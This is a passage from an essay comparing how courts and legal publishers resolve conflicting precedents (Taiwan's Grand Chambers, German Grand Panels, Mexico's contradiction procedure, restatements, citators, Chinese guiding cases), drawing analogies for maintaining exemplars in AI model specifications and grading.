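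Sometimes another court settles the question before the chamber does. In 2020, a criminal panel referred a question about revoking parole to the chamber, but the constitutional court struck down part of the provision at issue before the chamber ruled. Conventus Law (2021) reports that the chamber rejected the referral because the constitutional ruling already covered the question and bound the Supreme Court too.

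Referrals seem to be rare. In 2020, Baker McKenzie could point to only one Grand Chamber ruling, on estate tax. The hit-and-run ruling is numbered 2 for 2026, which suggests the administrative chamber still receives only a few questions a year. A low number could mean the panels mostly agree, or that they avoid referring questions when they disagree.

### Germany's duty to refer

Taiwan's procedure resembles an older German one. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, its highest court for civil and criminal cases, also sits in panels. Under section 132 of the Courts Constitution Act, a panel that wants to depart from another panel's ruling must first ask that panel whether it stands by its view. If it does, a Grand Panel for civil or criminal matters decides the question. If a civil panel disagrees with a criminal one, the two Grand Panels sit together. A panel can also refer a question of fundamental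 importance to a Grand Panel, an idea Taiwan borrowed.

The German procedure is slightly simpler. The referring panel has to consult only the panels whose rulings it wants to depart from, and section 138 lets the Grand Panel decide without a hearing. As in Taiwan, the Grand Panel's decision covers only the legal question and binds the referring panel in that case.

The process can still be slow. German courts sometimes know that a defendant either stole something or knowingly received it from the thief, but can't establish which. They have long convicted such defendants on an either-or basis. In 2014, one criminal panel proposed to end the practice, and other panels objected. The Grand Panel upheld it in 2017, in case GSSt 1/17. German lawyers call judges' reluctance to start this process *horror pleni*, or dread of the full court. Reluctant judges can easily avoid it by distinguishing the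 earlier ruling on some small difference in the facts, which hides the conflict but leaves it unresolved.

### Mexico's contradiction procedure

Mexico resolves conflicts between rulings after they arise. When two federal appeal courts adopt opposing views, the judges involved, the parties to either case and certain officials can report the contradiction. If both courts are in the same region, a regional body decides. Otherwise, the Supreme Court does. The deciding body can choose either view, write a third, or find that the two don't really conflict. Its decision binds courts in later cases but doesn't change the results of the original ones.

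Because the parties can report a conflict, the system depends less on judges admitting to one. Allowing a third answer is also useful, since two courts may have disagreed because both asked a poor question, and choosing between their answers would preserve the mistake.

Mexico has also changed how a ruling becomes binding. The Supreme Court used to have to decide the same way five times in a row, a rule that resembled the civil-law doctrine of jurisprudence constante. A constitutional reform in 2021 made the reasons in a single ruling binding if eight of the court's 11 justices supported them, or four of the five in one of its chambers. Federal appeal courts still had to decide the same way five times.

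Another reform, in 2024, cut the Supreme Court to nine justices, abolished its chambers and set the threshold at six votes. The required share of the full court therefore fell from about 73 percent to 67 percent.

Waiting for five rulings gives a court several chances to notice that a rule works badly on new facts, but lower courts may have to guess for years. A ruling by a large majority settles the question at once, but agreement among many judges about one case is weaker evidence than five rulings that the rule will suit later cases.

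### The designs compared

| Design | What triggers review | Who decides | What happens to the losing view | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's old resolutions | Judges notice a disagreement | A vote at a meeting of the court's judges | Lower courts generally stop following it | Little time, but no parties and often no facts |
| Taiwan's Grand Chambers | A panel needs a view that differs from an earlier ruling | Nine or 11 judges, mostly elected by colleagues | It stays on record, and a panel must refer the question again to revive it | Consultation, lawyers and a compulsory hearing |
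| Germany's Grand Panels | A panel wants to depart from a ruling and the other panel stands by it | Judges from across the court | Much the same as in Taiwan | Delay, and a temptation to avoid referral |
| Mexico's contradiction procedure | Someone reports two opposing views | A regional body or the Supreme Court | It stops guiding later cases, but old results stand | Courts apply both views until someone reports the conflict |

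Germany and Taiwan try to prevent conflicts between rulings, while Mexico resolves them after they arise. An AI developer probably needs to do both. People who add exemplars can check for conflicts first, but they will miss some, and a user or grader may be the first to notice that two exemplars can't both be right.

None of the designs removes the losing ruling from the record. Judges can cope because they know how to look for a later decision and understand that it prevails, but a model that searches a store of examples may find only the old one.

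### Two exemplars that point opposite ways

Suppose a spec contains OpenAI's shopkeeper exemplar, which approves a list of common shoplifting methods. Another team then adds an exemplar that approves refusing a user who claims to manage a railway station and asks how pickpockets work. A museum guard asks how visitors steal small objects. Formal models of precedent can define a conflict precisely, but a grader has a simpler problem, because each exemplar seems to cover the guard and they give opposite answers.

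The grader should first check whether the spec has changed, as the parole case suggests, because a newer clause on preventing theft might decide the matter. If not, the two teams can try to distinguish the exemplars. Perhaps the station manager asked for techniques detailed enough to practise, while the shopkeeper wanted to know what to watch for. In that case both exemplars can stay if the teams add the difference to both headnotes, so that the next grader doesn't have to rediscover it.

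If the teams can't find a difference they would be willing to apply to other requests, somebody has to choose. Taiwan's procedure is a good way to start. The grader sends both teams the guard's full conversation and a proposed answer, with a deadline for replying. If either team objects or stays silent, the question goes to a small group that includes someone from each team and a few people from neither. The group should be free to write a third answer, as in Mexico. It might decide to give all three users general warning signs but no instructions, which would mean revising both exemplars. It should also publish its reasons and any dissent, because the losing argument may be right for a slightly different request.

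This would be far too much work for every disagreement in a set of thousands. A developer could run both exemplars on a sample of recent requests and convene the group only if the exemplars often lead to different answers or a wrong answer could do serious harm. One editor could settle the rest, and anyone who disagreed could reopen the question with a new conversation.

Once the group has decided, the maintainers need to withdraw or rewrite the losing exemplar everywhere it is kept, including prompts, grading rubrics and searchable stores. They should also list any training data made from it. Mexico's rule about old results works for court cases, where people need to know that a dispute is over, but it suits test scores less well. A developer comparing a new model with last year's should grade both under the revised exemplar, because otherwise the effect of the new rules could be mistaken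 for a change in the model.

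## Restatements, casebooks and citation services

American judges and lawyers rely on restatements, casebooks and citators, though courts do not have to follow them. The American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, has written restatements since the 1920s. Professors compile casebooks for teaching, and publishers sell citators, which warn lawyers when a case may no longer be good law. Because judges and lawyers rely on these works, their makers have had to decide how much to shorten a case, when to keep a bad one and how to warn readers about it.

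### Section 90 and its layers

A restatement states case law as rules, with comments and short illustrations. The committee that proposed the American Law Institute (ALI) expected courts to give restatements about as much authority as an earlier decision of a state's highest court. *Relying on Restatements* (Balganesh, 2022) observes that courts now treat them as formal sources of law, even though a private organization writes them, and argues that this distorts the development of the common law.

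Section 90 of the second Restatement of Contracts (1981) shows how the format works. A promise usually binds the person who made it only if the other side gives something in exchange. Section 90 protects some people who gave nothing in exchange but acted on the promise, a doctrine called promissory estoppel. H2O's *Promissory estoppel*, a chapter in a free online casebook, reprints much of the section. The section's rule, or black letter, makes a promise binding if the person who made it should have expected somebody to act on it, somebody did, and a court can avoid injustice only by enforcing it. The court may limit the remedy.

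Comments explain the rule. Comment b lists considerations that bear on injustice, such as how reasonable it was to rely on the promise and how formally the promisor made it. Illustrations apply the rule to short sets of facts. In one, A promises not to foreclose B's mortgage for a certain time, B improves the land, and A cannot foreclose until that time has passed. The American Law Institute (2025) treats illustrations as integral parts of the comment. The reporters' notes, the last layer, list the cases and other sources behind the text. The Institute says that its members do not vote on these notes, which may not reflect its official opinion. A developer could use the same division to publish an editor's reasons for an exemplar without committing the company to every sentence.

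A restatement's rule and its comments can conflict. Section 90(2) makes a pledge to a charity binding without proof that the charity relied on it, but comment b says that reliance "need not be of substantial character", which suggests that some reliance is needed. *The Uncertain Role of Reliance in the Enforcement of Charitable Subscriptions* (Abely, 2022) criticizes the section for giving courts conflicting guidance. In *Congregation Kadimah Toras-Moshe v. DeLeo* (1989), a sick man had orally promised $25,000 to a synagogue and died without paying. The highest court of Massachusetts assumed that section 90 applied, read the comments to mean that reliance still mattered, and refused to enforce the promise. Similarly, a model that reads only a spec's clause could disagree with a grader that reads the commentary.

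### From a lawsuit to an illustration

Illustration 8 matches the facts of the D.C. Circuit's *Goodman v. Dicker* (1948). Emerson Radio's local distributors in Washington told some would-be dealers that their application for a franchise had succeeded and that 30 to 40 radios were on the way. The dealers hired salesmen and took orders, but received neither the franchise nor the radios. The trial court awarded them $1,150 for their expenses and $350 for lost profits. The appeal court upheld the award for expenses but struck out the lost profits.

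The drafters turned the parties into A, B and C and kept the $1,150, the 30 radios and the manufacturer's right to revoke such a franchise at will. They dropped Emerson, the city, the procedural history and the court's remarks on fair dealing. They also added that B misinforms A "erroneously", although the court did not say whether the distributors believed what they told the dealers. Somebody who reads only the illustration would think the case was about an honest mistake.

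That word sets up the contrast with Illustration 9, in which B gives the false information deliberately and A can recover the lost profit as well. Illustration 9 also changes other facts, which keeps the two from being an ideal pair. The manufacturer approves of the deception, A has to buy a dead dealer's assets for the benefit of the widow, and the manufacturer pays. Any of these changes might explain the larger award. The second set of facts probably comes from a different lawsuit, over a Chrysler dealership, which would explain the extra differences. Real cases rarely differ in only one respect, so an editor who wants a clean pair usually has to invent one of the two cases.

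Some illustrations are longer. Illustration 10 follows *Hoffman v. Red Owl Stores* (1965), a Wisconsin case about a baker who wanted to open a supermarket. The drafters kept the $18,000 price, the move to another town, the sale of the grocery and the bakery, and the franchisor's assurance that "everything is ready to go". These details matter because the baker relied on a series of assurances, losing more each time, and no single promise decided the case. An exemplar about a long conversation may likewise need several turns, since a summary of the last request could omit the reason for the answer.

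In several illustrations, the remedy also falls between full enforcement and none. The baker recovers his losses but no profit from the supermarket that never opened. In Illustration 12, a man lives on his father-in-law's land for 17 years after being promised it as a gift, but cannot prove the terms clearly enough to get the land. He gets a claim on it for the value of his improvements, up to their cost. Spec writers could use examples like these for requests that deserve partial help, which are hard to convey with one example of granting a request and another of refusing it.

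### Drafts, votes and later series

One or more reporters, usually professors, write each restatement. The American Law Institute's (ALI's) *Project Life Cycle* describes the process. Advisers and any ALI members who have joined a group for the project review a preliminary draft. The reporters revise it for the Council, which can send it back or pass it to the whole membership as a tentative draft. Members debate and vote on it at an annual meeting, and anything they reject returns to the reporters. Lawyers may cite an approved draft as the ALI's current position before the official text appears. Work on the second Restatement of Contracts began in 1962, and the official text did not come out until 1981.

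A later series can change a rule considerably. Section 90 of the first Restatement (1932) required reliance "of a definite and substantial character". The second series made this one of several considerations, listed in comment b. It also added the power to limit the remedy, protection for third persons who rely on a promise, and the special rule for charities.

In the meantime, the ALI and the courts had influenced each other. In *Drennan v. Star Paving Co*, reprinted by Chicago-Kent College of Law, a general contractor had used a paving company's bid to calculate its own, and the paving company then tried to back out. In 1958, California's highest court reasoned from section 90 that the company could not withdraw. The second Restatement included a similar rule in section 87(2). The ALI was therefore restating law that a court had partly derived from the first Restatement. A developer that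 builds new exemplars from its model's best answers runs a similar risk, because agreement between the exemplars and the model is then weak evidence that either is right.

A court that has adopted a section of an earlier restatement can keep following it for decades after a new one is published, so lawyers have to check which version their state follows. The ALI has published the third Restatement of Torts in separate parts, and Klein, a law professor, worries that too much fragmentation will make it harder to use and perhaps less relevant to judges and lawyers.

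### The majority rule or the better one

Despite its name, a restatement does more than report what courts already do, because courts in fifty states often disagree and its reporters then have to choose. Under the ALI's style manual, they are to consider what most courts do, where the law is moving, which rule fits best with the rest of the law and which rule is more desirable. These considerations can favor different rules.

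Some lawyers think the ALI has used this freedom too often without admitting it. Keyes (1985), in *The Restatement (Second): Its Misleading Quality*, complained that the second series kept the old name as if it still had the old purpose. Keyes quotes a letter from Erwin Griswold, a former dean of Harvard Law School, who thought courts welcomed a respectable source that let them "do what they would like to do". Wade, in *The Restatement (Second)*, called the charges "hypercritical and severe" and encouraged the ALI to carry on as before. Wade had been a reporter for the second Restatement of Torts and so was partly defending his own work. Keyes's complaint about labelling is stronger than the broader one, because even if a better rule deserves adoption, a judge who adopts it should know that most courts have not.

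Courts and Restatement drafters can disagree about how many states follow a rule, as they did in *Potter v. Chicago Pneumatic Tool Co.* (1997). Shipyard workers in Connecticut sued the manufacturers of vibrating tools that had injured their hands and arms. A draft of the third Restatement of Torts would have required them to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, and the drafters presented this as the prevailing rule. Connecticut's highest court surveyed the cases itself, concluded that most states did not impose such an absolute requirement, and declined to adopt it. The court also objected on policy grounds that the rule would burden injured people too heavily. It could check the drafters' claim only because the underlying cases were public.

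Restating a statute can also confuse readers by giving them a second version of the rule. US copyright law rests mainly on an act of Congress, and Copyright Alliance's *ALI Copyright Restatement Project*, a page by a group that campaigns for copyright owners, collects objections to the ALI's work on it. Andrei Iancu, who then ran the US patent office, warned in 2018 that an alternative wording of the act would cause confusion. The group is not neutral, but the same problem arises whenever an exemplar's headnote paraphrases a clause of a spec. The headnote could avoid it by quoting the clause and explaining only how it applies.

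An exemplar should also include a note on whether it records graders' existing practice or changes it. If most past answers conflict with the exemplar, people need to know that before they use older conversations as a guide.

### Casebooks and decisions that nobody should follow

Christopher Columbus Langdell, the dean of Harvard Law School, published *A Selection of Cases on the Law of Contracts* in 1871. American law students had mostly learned rules from lectures and treatises, but Langdell gave them court decisions and expected them to work out the rules. In the preface, he argued that the law has fewer fundamental doctrines than people suppose, that each one grew slowly through a series of cases, and that very few of the reported cases are needed to master it. He called the vast majority of reported cases "useless and worse than useless" for systematic study. He chose cases mainly to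 show how a doctrine developed and generally printed them by date within each topic.

Langdell also included a decision he thought was wrong. In *Adams v. Lindsell* (1818), a firm posted an offer to sell wool, and the buyers posted their acceptance. The firm sold the wool to somebody else before the acceptance arrived. The English court held that the buyers had made a contract when they posted it. Langdell later argued, in a summary of contract law he wrote for the book's second edition, that an acceptance has to reach the person who made the offer, so students could read the case and then the argument against it.

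Modern editors do this more openly. The H2O chapter prints *Kirksey v. Kirksey*, an Alabama case from the 1840s in which a man wrote to his brother's widow, who lived more than sixty miles away, and offered her a place to raise her family. She gave up her home and moved there with her children. Two years later he made her leave. The court held that he had promised a gift and owed her nothing. The judge who wrote the opinion was inclined to think her move was enough to make the promise binding, but his colleagues outvoted him.

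The editor places this case just after section 90, under which the widow would have had a much better chance. Students must then say which facts they would add for her to win under the older law of bargains. *Harvey v. Dow* (2008) follows. A woman spent about $200,000 on a house on her parents' land, and they refused to give her a deed. Maine had adopted the wording of section 90, and its highest court set aside a judgment for the parents because the trial judge had considered their vague statements about the future but not their conduct, including the father's help in building the house. Reading the cases in this order teaches students where the old rule failed, which would be hard to see from *Harvey* alone.

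The chapter also explains where section 90 came from. Churches and schools used to start building once they had collected enough pledges, and courts enforced the pledges by treating these gifts as bargains. Nobody objected to the results, but the courts' reasons did not fit the doctrine, so scholars wrote a new rule to explain the results. Similarly, if everybody approves of an example in a spec but the clause it is meant to illustrate would not produce that answer, the clause probably needs revision.

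Casebooks include cases for reasons other than correctness. *The Canons of Constitutional Law* (1998), by Jack Balkin and Sanford Levinson, distinguishes cases that are useful for teaching from those that an educated citizen should know and those that any serious theory has to explain. Jamal Greene's *The Anticanon* (2011) examines four notorious Supreme Court decisions, including *Plessy v. Ferguson*, which upheld racial segregation, and *Korematsu v. United States*, which upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans. Casebooks and judges still use them as examples of how not to decide cases. Greene argues that their reasoning was not unusually bad for the Court, and that they owe their status more to historical accident and to how later lawyers used them. Famous bad examples are therefore a poor guide to where mistakes are most likely. A team that collects its AI model's failures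 should expect the collection to overrepresent those that caused a scandal.

### How editors code later treatment

A casebook editor can warn students about an old decision in class or in a note, but a lawyer who finds the decision in a database needs the warning there. According to LexisNexis (2024), a publishing salesman named Frank Shepard began in the 1870s to list the later authorities that cited each case. LexisNexis now owns the service, Shepard's. Its main rival is KeyCite, which Westlaw introduced in the 1990s.

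Shepard's and KeyCite both mark a case with a coloured symbol and a short phrase describing what a later court did to it. Kirschenfeld (2016), in *Yellow Flag Fever*, explains that Shepard's uses a fixed, ranked list of phrases, while KeyCite takes its wording from the later decisions. In Kirschenfeld's tests, the fixed list was slightly more accurate. A later court may follow, distinguish, criticize or overrule a case, and there are many finer labels in between. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, sorted these labels into five groups and ranked them by severity for a test of language models. Some of the 239 citations in the test fell into more than one group.

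| Group | Typical labels | Severity | Citations in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalidated | Overruled, reversed | 5 | 30 |
| Criticized or questioned | Criticized, disagreed with, called into doubt | 4 | 49 |
| Limited or distinguished | Distinguished, not followed | 3 | 156 |
| Conflict noted | Among conflicting authorities | 2 | 16 |
| Neutral | Cited without negative treatment | 1 | 10 |

The ranking is useful because mistaking an overruled case for one that is still good law is much worse than confusing "criticized" with "questioned". But it treats "not followed" as less serious than "criticized", and a lawyer might reasonably prefer a court that criticizes the case but follows it over one that simply declines to follow it.

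A label on a whole case can also mislead. Vanderbilt University's research guide warns that a later court may have rejected a case on a different issue from the one a lawyer is citing it for. A case can also look sound even after a court has overruled an earlier case it relied on. LexisNexis (2025) marks such cases "At Risk".

### How often citators are wrong

In 2018, Paul Hellyer, a librarian at William & Mary Law School, compared Shepard's, KeyCite and Bloomberg Law's BCite. He took 73 decisions that the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit published in January 1984 and collected 357 later citations of them that at least one service had labelled negative. All three labelled the treatment negative in only 53. Filevine, which sells a competing citator, quotes his finding in its *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026) that the three services agreed on the kind of negative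 treatment in only 40, or 11 percent.

Hellyer then read the opinions and judged each label. Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) reports that he found failure rates of 33 percent for Shepard's, 38 percent for KeyCite and 72 percent for BCite, counting missed treatment, wrong descriptions and false alarms. The sample left out citations that every service treated as harmless, which are probably the majority, so these rates do not mean that a third of all Shepard's labels are wrong. It also left out any negative treatment that all three services missed, so the true number of omissions could be higher.

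Some of the errors were serious. The Supreme Court had later overruled four of the cases in the sample. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, each service mislabelled at least one of the four, and one service mislabelled three. Some of these mistakes led to wrong labels on related cases. The services were generally better at finding later decisions than at describing what those decisions had done. Hellyer was only one reader and could also have been wrong, but he pointed out that the services contradicted each other on almost 90 percent of the labels. None of the services marked any citation as open to interpretation.

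### Language models as citators

Reading thousands of new decisions a day is expensive, so several groups have tried using language models. The nonprofit Free Law Project started with Supreme Court cases. *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* (Gao, 2025) describes a test on about 1,000 records, 149 of which involved an overruled decision. The models read the six sentences before and after each citation. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet found more than 90 percent of the overruled decisions while keeping false alarms reasonably low.

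Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave models whole opinions and asked which earlier cases each one overruled. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 73 percent of 236 right. An answer counted only if it named every overruled case, and models sometimes stopped after the first. GPT-5 got 82 percent right on opinions since 1954 but 35 percent on those before 1882, although there were only 17 of these. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but finding the right passage in a long opinion seems to be a large part of the task.

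Overruling is relatively easy to identify because the court usually announces it. Demir and Canbaz used 239 of Hellyer's citations, excluding those he considered ambiguous, and asked models to classify how each citing case treated the earlier one. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose an acceptable group 79 percent of the time, but always answering "limited or distinguished" would have scored about 65 percent. On the detailed labels, GPT-5-mini did best with 68 percent. Adding three randomly chosen examples to its prompt reduced this to 58 percent, and examples lowered the score in five of the eight comparisons across models. These were 2025 models, several of them small, and current ones would probably do better.

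Some of the errors would be hard for anybody to avoid. When a court refused to follow *In re Matthews* because its rule led to unfair results, a model labelled the treatment "criticism" and the answer key labelled it "not followed", though both labels are accurate. In another case the model was clearly wrong. It misread the court as narrowing *Kail v. Heckler*, when the court was correcting a claimant's overbroad reading of that decision.

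The Free Law Project has since tried to build a better answer key. *Citator Expert Annotation Project* (Gao, 2025) reports that at least two legal experts read each citation and a third breaks ties. If they still cannot agree, they mark it "Ambiguous". The Free Law Project's software can also answer "Unverifiable" when it lacks good evidence. At the end of 2025, the organization planned to launch the finished citator in 2026 (*Our 2025 Director's Letter*, 2025).

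Filevine's citator, released in 2026, lets a lawyer check a highlighted passage instead of a whole case. It follows citations and also searches for similar reasoning, so it can find a 1985 decision and a 2005 decision that contradict each other even if neither cites the other. According to Legal Tech Monitor, a lawyer who checks one passage might not learn that a court reversed the case on another point. The company's evaluation paper tested a companion tool that looks for invented or distorted citations in briefs, so it doesn't measure how often the citator is right.

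### Pairs, bad examples and a treatment log

A developer writing a spec can easily avoid the difficulty with Illustrations 8 and 9, because it can invent requests freely. A second example could repeat the request in OpenAI's shopkeeper exemplar, add that the user plans to visit a rival's shop that afternoon, and give a refusal as the good answer. A third could specify a bookshop in the original request and keep the original answer, to show that the type of shop doesn't matter. The good and bad answers that OpenAI pairs in its spec help a reader recognize a good answer, but they don't show which change in the request would call for a different one.

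Examples like *Kirksey* are also worth keeping, but they should be in a separate collection that the deployed model does not search. Law students know that a casebook contains decisions they should not rely on, but a model might copy a rejected answer. A developer could label each bad or conflicting example with its status and an explanation of what is wrong, then use the examples to train reviewers and to test whether graders catch the mistakes.

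Exemplars in force need something like a citator, and a developer can build one more easily than a legal publisher can. Shepard's editors have to infer from pages of prose how a judge treated an earlier case, and Hellyer found that most of the errors arose there. A grader can record how they treated an exemplar as they grade. Each entry could give the exemplar's version, the part the grader used, a link to the conversation, and whether the grader applied, distinguished or doubted the exemplar, with one sentence of reasons. Graders should be allowed to enter "unclear". They will sometimes give a reason that did not drive their decision, so a second reviewer should read a sample of entries and every entry in which a grader doubted an exemplar.

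The log should also record which exemplars the editors wrote by analogy with an earlier one. If the team withdraws the earlier exemplar, the later ones should carry a warning until somebody has reread them. A regular search for similar requests with different approved answers would catch conflicts that no grader has noticed. The most useful entries may be routine ones, such as those showing that graders keep distinguishing an exemplar. Its headnote is then probably too broad, even if nobody has ever called the answer wrong.

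## Whether selected cases change what judges decide

Xu used 10,105 judgments from China Judgments Online to examine how often Chinese courts meet their duty to respond when a party cites a guiding case. Of these, 4,794 dated from 2019 to 2021 and contained the Chinese terms for "guiding case". The other 5,311 mentioned a search for similar cases.

Most judgments in the first group did not involve an identifiable guiding case. Usually the parties had called some other published case a guiding case, and in one judgment the court made the same mistake. Xu removed these judgments and merged those that belonged to one dispute or to a series of near-identical lawsuits. An appeal judgment usually repeats the arguments from the court below, so a single citation could otherwise be counted two or three times. Xu also merged 92 judgments involving one property developer into a single entry. This left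 806 matters involving guiding cases and 2,883 involving similar-case searches.

| What the court did with a guiding case | Matters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Raised it without prompting | 173 | 21.5% |
| Followed it after a party cited it | 24 | 3.0% |
| Answered a party's citation but did not follow the case | 74 | 9.2% |
| Did not answer a party's citation | 524 | 65.0% |
| Other | 11 | 1.4% |

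The 65 percent figure understates how often courts ignored parties' citations, because the total includes matters in which the court raised the guiding case itself. Parties cited a guiding case in 622 matters, and courts did not respond to the citation in 84 percent of them. In the 98 matters where courts did respond, they followed the cited case in 24.

Parties with weak claims have an incentive to cite guiding cases that don't fit, so a low rate of following doesn't prove that judges disobey guiding cases. Some parties submitted guiding cases as evidence, and several courts seemed unsure how to respond. One confirmed that the guiding case was authentic and then declined to accept it as evidence. But courts have a duty to answer bad citations too, and the duty is easy to meet. Courts that answered often wrote one sentence saying that the facts were different.

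Courts were even less likely to respond when parties raised similar cases. Parties submitted one or asked for a search in 2,626 matters, and courts did not respond in 94 percent of the judgments. This is less surprising, because courts may answer such requests outside the judgment. Even so, courts discussed similar cases or searches in 425 matters over 17 months, but discussed guiding cases in only 271 matters over three years. There are far more similar cases to choose from, and some come from the court that will hear the appeal. One judge wrote that a decision of the court directly above had "weak, latent binding force".

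### What happens on appeal

Scholars writing in English often call guiding cases "de facto binding", on the theory that judges follow them for fear of being reversed on appeal. Taiwan's lower courts followed the old precedents for roughly that reason. But Xu found no appeal that succeeded expressly because the lower court had ignored or misapplied a guiding case. Of the 524 matters in which a court did not respond to a citation of a guiding case, 355 were appeals, and the Supreme People's Court was among the courts that did not respond. One appeal court agreed that the lower court should have responded, but called the omission a "minor defect".

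Only one scholar had tried to support the theory with actual judgments. There were two, and both are weak evidence for it. In one, a property agency cited Guiding Case No. 1 on appeal, and the appeal court raised its award from 3,000 to 5,000 yuan but never mentioned the guiding case. In the other, a lower court applied Guiding Case No. 24 to an injured taxi passenger's claim. The appeal court thought this inappropriate but upheld the result.

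Xu's argument is harder to make in Liaoning, where Xu counts two decisions in which a higher court ordered a new trial because the lower court had not answered a citation. According to *Detecting the influence of the Chinese guiding cases* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), the provincial high court in one of these decisions also found that the dispute resembled the guiding case and that the failure to consult it had led to the wrong outcome. If so, the decision comes close to a reversal for not following a guiding case. Still, a single example from December 2021, ten years after the first guiding cases appeared, would give most judges little reason to fear reversal.

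### Which cases courts use

Chinese courts used a guiding case in 2,215 judgments in 2020, the highest annual count. They resolved 28.7 million cases that year, so about one in 13,000 used a guiding case. By the end of 2022, more than half of China's roughly 3,500 courts had never cited one.

The figure of 2,215 is generous, because 1,310 of those judgments never named a guiding case. The count comes from annual reports by Guo Ye and Sun Mei, two editors at a commercial legal database. According to Chen and colleagues, the reports include judgments in which a party cited a guiding case and the court didn't mention it but reached a result consistent with it. Some of those courts would have reached the same result anyway. Without the 1,310 judgments, the count is 905, or about one in 32,000 disputes. But most of the 28.7 million disputes surely raised no question that any guiding case answers,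 so neither ratio measures how often judges neglected a case they should have used.

Use is also concentrated on a few cases. Guiding Case No. 24 appeared in 247 of the 806 matters in Xu's sample, and courts raised it without prompting 101 times, more than all the other guiding cases combined. In that case, a car grazed an elderly pedestrian on a crossing. An expert assessment found that osteoporosis had contributed 25 percent to her fracture, but the court refused to reduce her compensation because her frailty was not a fault. Courts use the case often because many traffic claims in China have similar facts.

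Judges still apply No. 24 narrowly. Many have declined to apply it to complications that develop later, or to illnesses such as heart disease, which they distinguish from ordinary ageing. Some have cut compensation by 80 or 90 percent. Most also limit it to traffic accidents, and one court refused to apply it to a child who had injured someone's eye with a twig, because no vehicle was involved.

By contrast, parties cited No. 23 in 81 matters, while courts raised it in only three. It allows buyers to claim punitive damages even if they knew that a product was defective, which helps people who buy defective goods in order to sue. Some judges have used the part of its reasoning on who counts as a consumer to reject these buyers' claims. A citation count can therefore reflect a case's appeal to certain litigants more than how useful judges find it.

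The record of Guiding Case No. 24 suggests that, besides the hard requests OpenAI prefers, a spec should include some common, plain ones that graders keep answering differently, because few graders will ever need the answer to a rare puzzle.

### Copying without credit

Judges can also use a guiding case without naming it. Chen and colleagues looked for copied text as a sign of this, using a method that biologists developed to compare genes and proteins. They took the main points of two often-cited guiding cases and removed the names of statutes and a paragraph that merely restated an existing regulation. They compared the remaining text with the reasoning sections of about three million decisions from courts in Beijing and Shanghai.

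The program splits both texts into overlapping runs of four characters. When a run appears in both, it extends the two passages one character at a time and calculates their similarity as 1 − *d*/*l*, where *l* is the length of the passages and *d* is the smallest number of single-character changes that would turn one into the other. Two passages of 17 characters that are four changes apart score 1 − 4/17, or about 0.76. The program stops extending when the score falls below 0.5 and keeps matches of at least 30 characters.

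Such a low threshold catches a lot of legal boilerplate, so legally trained people checked every match twice without seeing its score. They rejected 206 of the 488 matches for No. 24. For No. 60, a case on food labels that emphasize a valuable ingredient such as olive oil, they rejected 25 of 103.

| Decisions in Beijing and Shanghai | No. 24 | No. 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Cite the case in the court's reasoning | 46 | 22 |
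| Reuse its text without citing it there | 280 | 76 |
| Mention the case anywhere, including in a party's arguments | 78 | 95 |
| Reuse its text without mentioning it anywhere | 269 | 62 |

For No. 24, silent copying is much more common than citation, whether or not a party's mention counts as a citation. For No. 60, citations outnumber silent copying only if parties' mentions count, because parties often cited the case and the court did not address it. It seems better to count only citations in the reasoning section, which contains what the court chose to rely on.

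One of the copied passages concerns a woman who dislocated her hip in a road accident. The insurer wanted to pay less because she had broken the neck of her femur 15 years earlier. The court refused, copying the reasons in Guiding Case No. 24 almost word for word without mentioning the case. It changed little more than the name and the injury. About half of the confirmed matches for No. 24 were like this. In these, the judges went beyond the main points and followed the fuller argument that comes after them. This is a good argument for keeping the reasons in an exemplar even if graders officially have to apply only its headnote.

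In 76 of the 78 confirmed matches for Guiding Case No. 60, judges used the case's explanation of a term but cited the national labelling standard or the official guidance on it instead. Some combined phrases from both sources into one definition. Chen and colleagues call this practice "statutory ventriloquy". It keeps legislation as the official basis for the ruling.

They attribute the silence to how courts evaluate judges. Appeals and reversals can hurt a judge's career, so judges have a reason to follow a guiding case, but citing it may give the losing side one more thing to attack. Reversals over guiding cases are rare, so I doubt that fear explains most of the copying. A busy judge might borrow a ready-made paragraph from the Supreme People's Court simply to save work.

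Copied text is good evidence that a judge saw a guiding case's wording, either in the case itself or in another judgment. When the researchers searched again for the arguments in No. 24's reasons, they found more than 300 matches and none from before the case's publication. But the copying doesn't show that the judge would otherwise have decided differently. A judge who already meant to award full compensation could have copied the wording to justify it.

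The study does provide a much better denominator than 28.7 million, namely the 397 decisions since January 2014 that mentioned both a pre-existing condition and the Tort Liability Law. Around 70 percent of them reused No. 24's text without citing it, and between 12 and 20 percent cited it. For No. 60, about a tenth of 650 potentially relevant decisions reused its text without citing it. These are two popular cases in two cities that encouraged judges to consult earlier decisions before most of the country did, so the rates may not hold for an obscure guiding case or a rural court.

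Missing judgments limit all this research. China Judgments Online has included at most about 70 percent of judgments in certain years and regions, and from around 2021 coverage of some fields, such as administrative litigation, began to fall below 10 percent. Xu found a little over 40 percent of the explicit citations that Guo and Sun had counted for the same years. Guo and Sun's count fell from 856 in 2019 to 646 in 2021, but fewer judgments were going online, so the drop doesn't show whether judges had begun to cite guiding cases less.

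### Experiments with a war crimes appeal

Researchers have to control which precedent a judge sees to find out what the judge would have decided without it. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) did this with an appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied an army that he knew was committing war crimes, but his help went to its war effort as a whole. The legal question was whether aiding and abetting requires help "specifically directed" at the crimes. The researchers chose international law because few judges would already know the answer.

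They gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes with the briefs, facts, trial judgment, statute and one earlier ruling by the tribunal's appeals chamber. One version of that ruling favored the general and the other did not, but both were weak precedents. The favorable one included the "specifically directed" requirement only in a remark that was not needed to decide the case. The unfavorable one concerned an officer in the same organization as the perpetrators, so a judge could distinguish it from the general's case. The researchers also varied the defendant, who was either a sympathetic Croat or an unsympathetic Serb.

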